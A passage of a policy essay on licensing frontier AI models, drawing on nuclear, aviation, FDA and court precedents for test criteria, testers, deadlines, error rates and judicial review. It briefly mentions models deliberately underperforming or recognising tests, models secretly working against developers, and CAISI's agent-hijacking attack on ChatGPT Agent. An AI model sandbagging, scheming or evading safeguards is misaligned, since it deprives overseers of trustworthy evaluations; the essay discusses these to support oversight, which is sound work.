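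Rozenshtein describes the private letter as a way to avoid the delay of notice and comment. He thinks that if Washington is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process. Export law was written mainly to keep goods and technology from foreign adversaries, and there is a case for not announcing such controls months ahead. That case does not extend to a safety test that a developer can prepare for.

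### A nuclear rule with secret details

A nuclear plant's private guards must be able to defeat a particular level of attack, called the design basis threat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission raised that level after September 11, in secret orders issued in April 2003. The advocacy group Public Citizen and a Californian group sued because the commission had changed its rule without a rulemaking. The case ended when the commission agreed to hold one.

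The public text of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) describes the attackers in general terms. They may be willing to die, have help from an employee, arrive in several groups at several entrances, bring a bomb by boat or attack the plant's computers. The text omits the number of attackers, their exact weapons and the size of the bomb. The commission put such details in "adversary characteristics documents", which only people with clearance and a need to know could read.

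The commission received 919 comments, nearly all from individuals. People could argue about the secret details without seeing them. Some, for example, wanted plants to prepare for 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on September 11. Without saying what number it had chosen, the commission replied that government reports disagreed about whether September 11 had been a single attack, and that it had considered this in a statistical analysis.

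Comments on the public wording had more effect. The draft required plants to defend against "one or more teams". Commenters pointed out that a plant could read this as permission to prepare for just one team. The commission denied that the wording was ambiguous, but changed it to list each combination of groups and individuals that a plant must be ready for.

During the comment period, the commission showed drafts of the secret documents to plant operators, at the request of their trade association. It also showed them to New Jersey and Illinois, which had obtained clearance. Several commenters objected that the commission had consulted the industry privately. The commission replied that it had shared the drafts so that plants could plan their defences, and that it had neither received nor considered any private comments on the rule.

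The industry complained that the commission could change the secret documents without consulting anyone, and wanted them made formally part of the rule. The commission refused. It said the documents were unenforceable guidance and therefore exempt from public comment, and that it could revise them as intelligence changed if it stayed within the public text.

This is the weakest part of the arrangement. A plant has to defend itself "with high assurance" and cannot plan a defence without some idea of how many attackers to expect, so the secret figure hardly seems like optional advice. A court following the D.C. Circuit's reasoning about body scanners might well treat it as binding. The commission also may not consider cost when it decides what protection is adequate, but it acknowledged that cost might affect the details of how plants comply, including those in the secret documents. Outsiders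 cannot check whether the commission kept the two kinds of decision separate.

Public Citizen went back to court, joined by New York State. In the Ninth Circuit's *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), they objected that the rule did not require plants to defend against air attacks and that the commission had relied on information the public could not see. All three judges rejected the second objection. The Atomic Energy Act specifically allows the commission to withhold security information, and the majority held that the usual disclosure cases, which concern ordinary facts, did not apply. The court did not decide whether the secret documents were really guidance.

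The judges disagreed about attacks by aircraft. The majority accepted that private guards cannot shoot down an airliner and that other agencies were guarding against hijackings. Judge Thomas dissented. The commission had cited its own engineering studies, which it said confirmed that a crash was unlikely both to damage a reactor core and to release dangerous radiation. Thomas noted that every study available in the record, including some the commission had ordered, found that some plants might not withstand the impact of a commercial jet. The unseen studies may have been better, but commenters could not check them for mistakes.

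### Bomb detectors and a second docket

When the Federal Aviation Administration published proposed criteria for machines that search checked baggage for explosives, it left out the sensitive parts. A bomber who knew which explosives the machines had to detect, and in what amounts, could use a different explosive or a smaller amount.

The public criteria required a machine to work automatically, without relying on its operator's skill. It had to find explosives whatever their shape or position, without harming people or luggage, and screen at least 450 bags an hour. The secret tables specified which explosives it had to detect, in what quantities and how often, and how many false alarms it could raise.

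The agency directed ordinary comments to a public docket and any that mentioned secrets to a security office. Prospective manufacturers and others with a genuine need for the full text could request it if they had the right clearances. The agency issued the final criteria in September 1993.

The agency used the same method when it added criteria for machines that detect detonators. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Explosives Detection Systems* (1998), the public part drew one comment, from the Air Line Pilots Association, and the secret part drew five. The pilots objected that a machine that looked only for detonators would miss explosives without one, which might be unstable enough to go off by themselves. The agency answered this objection in public and kept its plan. It answered the other five comments in a non-public docket and added a detonator to the secret list because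 of the comments.

So people outside the agency did correct a classified annex, and they corrected the kind of detail that the public could not have checked. This was better than the nuclear commission's process, which took no comments on its secret documents. But nobody without clearance can tell whether the agency answered the five well, or which of their requests it did not grant.

Careful consultation on the criteria did not guarantee good testing. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 1994 report by Congress's auditors, found that the certification process did not adequately test whether new machines were effective and reliable. The National Academies later reported that three systems had passed, all made by one company. The method lasted, and the Transportation Security Administration's *Criteria for Certification of Explosives Trace Detection Systems* (2002) applied it to machines that detect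 traces of explosives.

An AI regulator couldn't copy it exactly, because a developer that reads the benchmark tasks could train its model to fail them. Scan ​manufacturers don't pose this problem, since one that reads the secret list and builds a scanner to catch those explosives has done what the government wanted. It would be safer to show the AI tasks to cleared people who do not work for any developer under review.

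### How long it takes

The government cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on July 8, 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two months later, in early September. The table shows how long five security rules took to go from proposal to final rule.

| Rule | Proposed | Final | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines to use explosives detectors | July 1989 | September 1989 | 2 months |
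| Criteria for explosives detectors | November 1992 | September 1993 | 10 months |
| Nuclear design basis threat | November 2005 | March 2007 | 16 months |
| Criteria for detonator detectors | August 1996 | April 1998 | 19 months |
| Airport body scanners | March 2013 | March 2016 | 35 months |

The nuclear and scanner rules took even longer, counting from the original decision. Plants had been following the secret orders for almost four years when the commission finished its rule, and scanners had been the main check at airports for about six years when the scanner rule was finished.

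The rule made fastest shows the risk of haste. After the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in December 1988, Congress gave the aviation agency 60 days to act. The agency based its rule on a detection technology that was already available. Eight months after the final rule, a presidential commission criticised both the detection requirements and the technology's performance. Congress then barred the agency from requiring any more machines until it had certified that they could detect the bombs terrorists were likely to use, so the agency needed the 1993 criteria.

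Waiting for comments accounts for less of the delay than the agency's own work. The nuclear commission kept its comment period open for three and a half months out of sixteen, including an extra month that the industry requested because of the holidays. The agency's own work took most of the rest, though some of that work was reading and answering the comments. Mark and Scher recommend that Congress also exempt AI rules from White House review, which can take up to six months in total. This exemption could save more time than abolishing a 60-day comment period, but companies, advocacy groups and members of the public would lose the chance to request meetings with the White House reviewers about a rule.

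A rule doesn't have to change as often as the products it covers. The nuclear commission issued its public description of the threat in 1977 and made major revisions in 1994 and 2007. It could change the secret details more often, after regular reviews with intelligence agencies. An AI rule could also go years between major revisions if it described an ability and left out the benchmark.

### How much to exempt

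Mark and Scher argue for exempting AI licensing from notice and comment. They expect models and safety techniques to change faster than an agency can write rules, so a regulator following the ordinary steps would miss the newest model. Congress can waive the requirement when it creates the agency. With a waiver, the regulator also wouldn't have to announce months in advance which ability it was worried about. Such an announcement might lead a developer to release its model early.

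The other side's best evidence is that comments fixed the loophole about teams in the nuclear rule and added a missing detonator to a secret list. A regulator facing an emergency can already claim good cause to skip notice and comment. A regulator that doesn't consult the public will still consult someone in private. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) notes that President Trump's order told agencies to design the voluntary framework with AI developers and named no other group. It argues that leading firms may be quite happy with a process that depends on officials' discretion, because they have access to the officials and their smaller rivals do not.

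Speed is a good reason to exempt the parts of a test that change quickly, but not the standard itself. Congress could require notice and comment for the standard and let the agency revise a classified annex without it. The statute should state that exemption explicitly, because another court might reject the nuclear commission's claim that its annex was only guidance. It should also limit the annex to measuring the ability described in the public text. Otherwise, an agency could publish a rule about hacking and use the annex to regulate something else.

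ACUS (1983) recommended that in emergencies an agency issue an interim rule, which takes effect at once, and amend it after taking comments. This suits AI fairly well, since a regulator would learn a lot from the first few models it tested. The interim rule could become permanent, though, as nearly happened with the body scanners. An expiry date after, say, a year would give the agency a reason to finish the final rule.

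Cleared outsiders could then comment on the annex, though the value of their comments would depend on who got the clearances. The nuclear commission let plant operators and officials from New Jersey and Illinois read the secret part of its criteria, while Public Citizen had to argue from the published text. The aviation agency offered its full criteria mainly to companies that hoped to sell it machines. An AI regulator that cleared only the staff of the largest developers would hear very little about whether its threshold was too lenient or disadvantaged their competitors. It could also clear some academics, a few engineers from smaller firms, and state officials.

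## Running the test: testers, access, deadlines and errors

Once an AI regulator sets its criteria, it has to choose who will run the test. It could use a government laboratory, private assessors it has accredited, or the maker's own staff under supervision. Aviation regulators have long relied on the maker's staff, and after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, investigators examined how well that worked.

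### Three possible testers

A government laboratory has no product to sell and can use classified information about threats. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's staff got early access, which helped them understand the system, and later attacked the released version. They found two new vulnerabilities, but at first thought OpenAI's other protections would stop an attacker from using them. After further analysis, they combined the vulnerabilities with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and this attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have used it to control the computer systems the agent could reach and to impersonate the user on websites. But government laboratories usually pay staff less than AI companies do, and they answer to politicians who may favour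 one company over another.

Private assessors can pay their staff more and work for several regulators. But a maker that chooses and pays its own assessor can pick a lenient one, as European carmakers could under the old type-approval rules. A regulator can reduce this risk by assigning assessors itself and withdrawing accreditation from those that miss too many problems. The proposed FRONTIER Act would use licensed verifiers.

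The maker already has the model, the engineers and the computing power, so it can run far more tests than any outsider, but it also has the strongest interest in passing.

### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agrees a separate set of requirements for each new design:

1. The FAA lists the rules the design must meet, called the certification basis. Most come from published regulations. One, for example, requires that everyone aboard a large airliner can get out within 90 seconds using half the exits. If the design has a novel feature that the regulations don't cover, the FAA writes a special condition for it.
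2. The manufacturer writes a certification plan, which sets out how it will show that the design meets each requirement. It might use a calculation for one, a laboratory test for another and a flight for a third.
3. The FAA decides which of these demonstrations to check itself and which to delegate.
4. The manufacturer carries out the plan, and the FAA or its delegates review the results.
5. The FAA issues a type certificate. The manufacturer must then report serious failures that come to light in service.

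The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check everything. Good Morning America explains that Congress therefore set up Organization Designation Authorization, a programme in which manufacturers do part of the certification work. At Boeing, employees called authorised representatives act for the FAA while Boeing pays their salaries.

### What the 737 MAX investigations found

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor had set off MCAS, new software that pushed the plane's nose down.

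In October 2019, an international panel of aviation experts concluded that the FAA had been too little involved, and knew too little about MCAS, to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it (AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019)). Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the design and that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of the employees who could approve changes on the FAA's behalf. But the panel wrote that with enough FAA oversight, the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" (quoted in AVweb's *Review Panel*).

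Congressional investigators were harsher. In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its managers' lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". They also found "inherent conflicts of interest", according to Business Jet Traveler, and several cases in which Boeing's authorised representatives had not told the FAA about safety concerns. Boeing itself had withheld the result of a simulator test in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction. Federal guidelines assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds, but Boeing had no legal duty to disclose the result.

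The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, complained that the plane was "compliant and not safe". An independent laboratory that accepted the four-second assumption would probably have passed it too. Outside testers would have removed the conflict of interest, but the FAA also needed people who knew enough about MCAS to question the assumption. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gave the FAA the power to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and set penalties for supervisors who interfere with them.

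An AI regulator would struggle to meet the panel's condition, at least at first. CAISI is small, and a regulator without enough experts can't tell which of a developer's tests to doubt. The regulator could still let developers run most of the tests if outside assessors repeated a sample that the developers couldn't predict, and if government staff ran the classified tasks. The developers' testers would need a way to contact the regulator directly and legal protection for doing so.

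### The "Certified Safe" proposal

*Certified Safe* adapts the aircraft process to AI. The one large change is that the regulator gets involved before the product exists, because a developer needs its permission to train any model using more than a set amount of computing power. The later steps, from the agreed requirements to the conditions of release, follow aviation closely.

The proposal cites aviation's safety record as a reason for copying the FAA. American commercial aviation had only two deaths from 2010 until the proposal appeared in 2024, despite more than ten million flights a year. That record excludes the 346 people who died on 737 MAX aircraft flown by foreign airlines, even though the FAA had certified the design.

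Besides the lack of complete requirements and reliable experiments, *Certified Safe* names three main obstacles to its plan:

- a developer might use a model without approval, for example inside the company;
- a threshold based on computing power may sweep in models that are safe;
- the process could burden American developers enough to slow innovation.

Unapproved use inside a company has looked more serious since the Hugging Face break-in, which a certificate for public release would not have prevented. But the lack of good requirements and experiments is still the most fundamental problem. Aircraft engineers can calculate the load on a wing and then break one to check, while AI testers have no comparable theory of what makes a model safe. The proposal recommends starting work on both at once. It also recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers, which the Boeing case supports.

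### What AI testers need

Outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, little information about it and little time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). They point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means. A regulator could be more specific about the access it requires.

Testers need several versions of the model. When METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final version and a "railfree" one. It also supplied the raw chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem before answering. Testers can search this text for signs that the model has identified the task as a possible test or is deliberately underperforming. They also need setup instructions, because a tester who sets up a tool badly may conclude that a capable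 model is weak. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, its coding tool.

METR's team had only six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, up from an initial two, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The team had so much material that it handed much of the analysis to AI agents, though it considered their judgment significantly worse than human researchers'.

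Computing power matters because rare successes can be dangerous. An attacker with a large budget could keep trying until an attempt works. If a model manages a particular attack once in 100 attempts, a tester who has enough computing power for only 10 attempts will miss it about 90% of the time, while one who has enough for 300 will see it at least once about 95% of the time.

Classified tasks require secure buildings and staff with security clearances, whether the developer sends its weights to a government facility or the government brings its tasks to a secure room on the developer's premises.

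Testers can protect developers' secrets fairly well if they make the effort. METR (2026) says its staff mark documents and message channels with one of six confidentiality levels. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers. METR checks new employees' backgrounds and has them practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

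In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later. But both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publication as late as October 5, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. They worried that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One proposed safeguard would bar an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. Anthropic disputed that the report fairly described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of evaluators' reports.

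Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on October 15. It gave six METR employees company hardware, desks and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models stayed off limits. Anthropic withholds the design because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it may share it when the stakes justify doing so, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

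OpenAI followed on November 16 with four assessors. The table compares the terms at the two companies.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and company practices | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
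| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to |
| METR, at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards success at tasks | Covers only that run at first |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |
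| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Study models' inner workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish lessons |

Altman had promised "employee-like access", and critics said OpenAI's terms fell well short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said conversations with employees help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

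Restricting conversations seems particularly risky after the 737 MAX, since some Boeing employees knew about problems that never reached the FAA. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This is a useful protection, as is the rule that OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

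Both companies choose their own assessors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, METR takes no money from AI companies. But Anthropic is also working with Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least a billion dollars to develop new safeguards. This relationship is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own requirement that evaluators not depend on it financially.

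A regulator could keep much of Anthropic's arrangement with METR, but it should choose the assessors itself and receive their reports without redactions. The public version could then leave out real secrets, and the regulator would be able to judge whether the omissions were justified.

### What drug deadlines did to decisions

A deadline protects makers from a slow regulator, but it may also cause hasty decisions. In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect large fees from drug companies, and in exchange the agency promised to decide 90% of drug applications on time. It had six months for the most urgent drugs and, since 1997, ten for most others. If it was late too often, it risked losing money that paid for its staff.

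In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of these deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, and counted how many later had a severe safety problem, meaning a withdrawal or a new "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. They found such problems in 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others. The FDA pointed out mistakes, and Carpenter admitted missing "four or five" warnings but said the agency's records had errors too. His corrected figures, in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, were 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few misclassified drugs could change the result noticeably.

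*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) revisited the question with more data. For urgent drugs still under review, the monthly chance of approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and it fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed. In a sample of 337 drugs, the odds of a new black box warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. The paper suggests that hurried reviewers neglected the final discussions about warnings and risk management. Unlike a missed deadline, which everyone can see at once, a bad approval may take years to come to light.

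Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed these results in *Time Enough for Safety*. They found errors in the data and said the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. For instance, a drug with unusual risks might take longer to review and cause more trouble later. After cleaning the data and adding controls, they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so neither side was entirely disinterested.

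Later work supports the idea that rushing does harm. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, even without an official deadline. Drugs approved in those surges had more serious side effects. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Cohen, Gurun and Li propose a "holding tank", in which some drugs approved in a busy period would get another review before final approval.

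On balance, deadlines clearly bunch approvals together, and it is plausible but unproven that the bunching harms patients.

### Thirty days or ninety

None of these studies compares a 30-day deadline with a 90-day one, so they can't show that 90 days would make AI reviews safer. They suggest that reviewers may rush before any fixed date. Still, Trump's order allows the government at most 30 days, which is very little time to follow up a surprising result. CAISI, for example, needed a second look to see that the flaws in ChatGPT Agent were dangerous.

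If a model stays competitive for six months, its developer loses a sixth of that time to a 30-day review and half to a 90-day review. The longer review would also need more testers. With 20 models a year, testers would have between one and two models in hand on an average day under a 30-day review, and about five under a 90-day review.

A better rule would set 30 days for every model and allow an extension to 90 only if the testers stated in writing which specific danger was unresolved. If 4 of 20 models needed the extension, the average wait would be 42 days. The head of the testing office should have to approve each extension, so that testers couldn't use it just to clear a backlog.

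The default when the regulator misses its deadline can depend on how the developer plans to release the model. A developer that could still switch the model off could reasonably be allowed to release it without a decision, but one that plans to publish the weights should have to wait. The regulator should also have to report how often it misses its deadline, because it loses nothing when a missed deadline blocks a release.

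### How often a good test is wrong

Suppose developers submit 20 models a year, 2 of them are dangerous, and the test is right 90% of the time on both kinds. On average, it stops 1.8 of the 2 dangerous models and 1.8 of the 18 safe ones. Half the models it stops are therefore safe, because safe models are nine times as common as dangerous ones. It also lets through an average of one dangerous model every five years.

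The regulator can add a second test or move the threshold. The table assumes that the second test is also 90% accurate and that its errors are independent of the first test's. The stricter threshold catches 95% of dangerous models but clears only 80% of safe ones, while the looser threshold catches 80% of dangerous models and clears 95% of safe ones.

| Rule | Dangerous models held | Safe models held | Share of holds that are mistaken | Dangerous models released |
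|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 1.8 | 1.8 | 50% | 0.2 |
| Hold only if the model fails both tests | 1.62 | 0.18 | 10% | 0.38 |
| Hold if the model fails either test | 1.98 | 3.42 | 63% | 0.02 |
| One test, stricter threshold | 1.9 | 3.6 | 65% | 0.1 |
| One test, looser threshold | 1.6 | 0.9 | 36% | 0.4 |

Holding only models that fail both tests does better on both kinds of error than loosening the threshold of a single test, and holding models that fail either test does better than tightening it. This is because a second test adds information, while changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other.

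The best way to combine the two tests depends on how much harm comes from releasing a dangerous model compared with holding a safe one. Compared with using one test, holding only models that fail both spares 1.62 safe models a year but releases 0.18 more dangerous ones. That is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does less than nine times as much harm as holding a safe one. If it does more, the regulator should hold any model that fails either test. Releasing a model that could help someone shut down a power grid would surely do much more than nine times the harm of delaying a safe one by a few weeks.

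These gains disappear if the second test repeats the first one's mistakes, so a different team should run it with different tasks. The regulator also has to limit how often a developer can resubmit a model. A dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing one test, but it would have a 41% chance of passing at least once if the developer could submit it unchanged five times.

When a model fails, its developer should be told which ability or behaviour caused the hold, even if the developer can't see the task. The developer could then fix the model or ask for the second test, which would have a deadline of perhaps two weeks. Mistaken holds matter much less if the regulator corrects them quickly.

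### When to test again

A certificate covers only the product the tester examined. Boeing had the MAX certified as a new version of the 737, a plane from the 1960s, so parts of the design only had to meet older rules. An AI developer could similarly present a much more capable model as an update.

The regulator should compare each update with the last version that had a full test. Suppose it requires a retest whenever an update raises a model's score by more than 5%. If it compared each version only with the one before, a developer could release ten updates that each raise the score by 4% and never trigger a retest. The final version would score 48% higher than the one the regulator had tested.

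Some other events should also trigger a retest:

- The developer weakens a safeguard, gives the model new tools or lets it use much more computing power on each task.
- The developer opens a model to the public after releasing it only to selected partners, or publishes its weights.
- Someone finds a way around the safeguards that gives attackers a serious new ability.
- The model causes a serious incident, or behaves in use in a way that contradicts its test results.
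- Test tasks leak, or testers find a flaw in the test that could have changed the result.

After most changes to a model, the developer needs to repeat only the tests that the change affects. If it replaces the filter that screens requests about biology, for example, it doesn't need to repeat the hacking tests. If it publishes the weights, the model needs a full examination, because users can then remove the safeguards.

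A regulator will not hear about every such event, so it also needs a regular check. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a fixed month, whether or not the companies were about to release anything. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. A check like this could catch dangerous models that a developer uses internally and never submits for release.

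## Giving reasons and answering to the courts

A developer whose model fails a government test can accept the decision, fix the model or ask a court to overturn the refusal. American judges review the decision mainly on what the regulator wrote down at the time, without repeating the test. A regulator that expects its refusals to stand therefore has to write each one with a sceptical judge in mind.

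### What a refusal must contain

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that denies a written application must promptly notify the applicant and briefly state its grounds. A court needs rather more than that to review a decision properly. Suppose a regulator refuses to let a developer publish the weights of a new model. Its decision should include:

- the criterion it applied, for example that nobody may publish the weights of a model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help;
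- the evidence, such as that the model took over a simulated network in 9 of 12 attempts, with the version tested and the tools it had;
- the reasons that connect the two, including why a milder measure would not be enough;
- the record, meaning everything the official had to hand when deciding, including the developer's reply and any disagreement among the testers.

The record matters because courts judge an agency on the reasons it gave when it acted and ignore better ones its lawyers think of later, a rule the Supreme Court set in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). If the testers didn't log which version of the model they attacked, the government can't easily fill the gap in court.

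The export-control letter that took Fable offline in June 2026 would have done badly by this standard. It cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses but, as Harvard Law Review points out, did not explain which of those uses the models made possible. Just Security suggested that Commerce publish guidance on the threat, the steps that would remove it, and the likelihood that other models had the same weakness. The information about other models would have shown whether the government was treating Anthropic like its competitors.

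### The car restraints case

Courts usually judge an agency's reasoning by the test from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), which arose later in the dispute over passive restraints. In 1977 the government had ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or seat belts that close around the passenger automatically. It expected airbags in about 60% of new cars. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in 99% of new cars, and people could detach most of these belts and leave them detached. NHTSA, under a new administration, concluded that the belts might save few lives for their cost of about $1 billion, and cancelled the whole requirement. State Farm and other insurers sued.

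The Administrative Procedure Act tells courts to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court gave four examples, which the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) quotes. An agency fails if it:

- relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- entirely overlooks an important aspect of the problem;
- gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence in front of it;
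- reaches a conclusion too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

All nine justices faulted NHTSA for not discussing whether it could require airbags instead, if detachable belts were the problem. Five of them also thought NHTSA had dismissed the belts too quickly, because a passenger too lazy to fasten an ordinary belt might well be too lazy to detach an automatic one, and so would be protected by it. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the other four, accepted NHTSA's explanation on the belts and added that a new administration may reasonably weigh costs and benefits differently from the last.

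The justices sent the question back to NHTSA without ordering airbags, and in 1984 the government issued a new passive-restraint rule. Such review typically makes an agency reconsider its decision. An AI regulator would repeat NHTSA's mistake if it blocked a model because of one jailbreak without considering whether a better filter would stop it, or if it abandoned a test because developers had found a way around part of it.

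### When applicants say the criteria shifted

Makers of flavoured vaping liquids complained that the FDA had changed its test after they had prepared for it, a complaint AI developers might one day repeat. To get the FDA's permission to sell a new tobacco product, a company must show that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". Vaping may help adults give up cigarettes, but sweet flavours attract teenagers. In September 2021 the FDA refused two companies' applications. It said they lacked strong evidence, such as a randomised trial or a study that followed users over time, that the companies' flavours helped smokers more than tobacco-flavoured liquids did.

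The companies replied that the FDA's earlier guidance had led them to think they wouldn't need long studies. The guidance had also said that their plans for keeping the products away from teenagers were critical, but the FDA then refused the applications without reading those plans. The full Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with the companies in 2024 and accused the FDA of sending them on a "wild goose chase".

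In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously threw out that ruling. An agency may change its position if it acknowledges the change, gives good reasons for it and considers how far people had relied on the old position. But the justices found that the FDA had not changed its position on the evidence it required, because its guidance had never promised that weaker studies would be enough. They sent the case back to the Fifth Circuit to decide whether reading the unread plans could have made any difference.

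I think this is sound as law, but it gives regulators an incentive to keep their guidance vague, which makes a change of position hard to prove, or to publish nothing, which makes it harder still. A company refused under an unpublished standard could invoke fair notice, the principle that saved Chrysler from a recall in 1998, but it would have to persuade a court that the principle covers refusals as well as penalties. Congress could remove the incentive by requiring that the criteria for a model be fixed on the day its developer submits it. The regulator could then apply a newer criterion only if it identified a serious danger that the old one missed, much as the FDA can reopen an agreed trial design only for a substantial scientific issue.

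### Who can sue, and when

Anyone suing the government in federal court must show a concrete injury that the government's action caused and that a court could remedy. A developer barred from selling its model would easily qualify, and its customers may too. Legion Legaltech, a company that used Fable, sued over the June export controls, though Anthropic did not. In 2025 the Supreme Court let retailers challenge the FDA's refusal to authorize a vaping product they wanted to sell.

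People who think a regulator has approved something dangerous have a much harder time getting into court. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that a group of doctors could not challenge the FDA's rules on an abortion drug, because they neither used nor prescribed it and could not show that the rules had injured them. A resident who feared that a newly approved AI model might help someone attack the local water supply would probably fail for similar reasons. Courts therefore hear mostly from those who want a product released. If a legislature wants mistaken approvals corrected as well, it will need another check, such as an inspector general who reviews a sample of approvals.

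A challenger must usually also wait for a final decision, one that completes the agency's deliberations and has legal consequences. An informal announcement can qualify. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The government argued that the post was not a final decision, partly because Hegseth had no power to make it. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California disagreed, because a cabinet member had issued an order in unqualified terms that took effect at once. She also reasoned that if courts could not review orders that an official lacked the power to give, the worst abuses would escape review.

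An informal request, like the one that limited the launch of GPT-5.6, leaves a court with nothing to review. A regulator can also avoid making a final decision by never finishing its evaluation. Courts can compel an agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably, but they are reluctant to do so. If a product can't be released until the regulator approves it, the statute should treat a missed deadline as a refusal that the developer can challenge the next day.

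### What a court can order, and how quickly

A court that finds a refusal unlawful normally cancels it and tells the agency to decide again. The agency may then refuse again for better reasons. If cancelling a decision would do serious harm, the court can leave it in force while the agency corrects it, as the D.C. Circuit did with the airport body scanners. Judges can also issue an injunction, which forbids officials to do something, and can suspend a decision while a case is going on. They can't award damages under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a developer that loses six months of sales to an unlawful refusal can't recover the lost income under that Act.

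| Case | Decision challenged | Last ruling so far | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car restraints (*State Farm*) | October 1981 | June 1983 | 20 months |
| Wind farms (*Ralls*) | September 2012 | July 2014 | 21 months |
| Vaping liquids (*Wages and White Lion*) | September 2021 | April 2025 | 42 months |
| TikTok | April 2024 | January 2025 | 9 months |
| Anthropic, in California | February 2026 | August 2026 | 6 months |
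| Anthropic, in Washington | March 2026 | September 2026 | Under 7 months |

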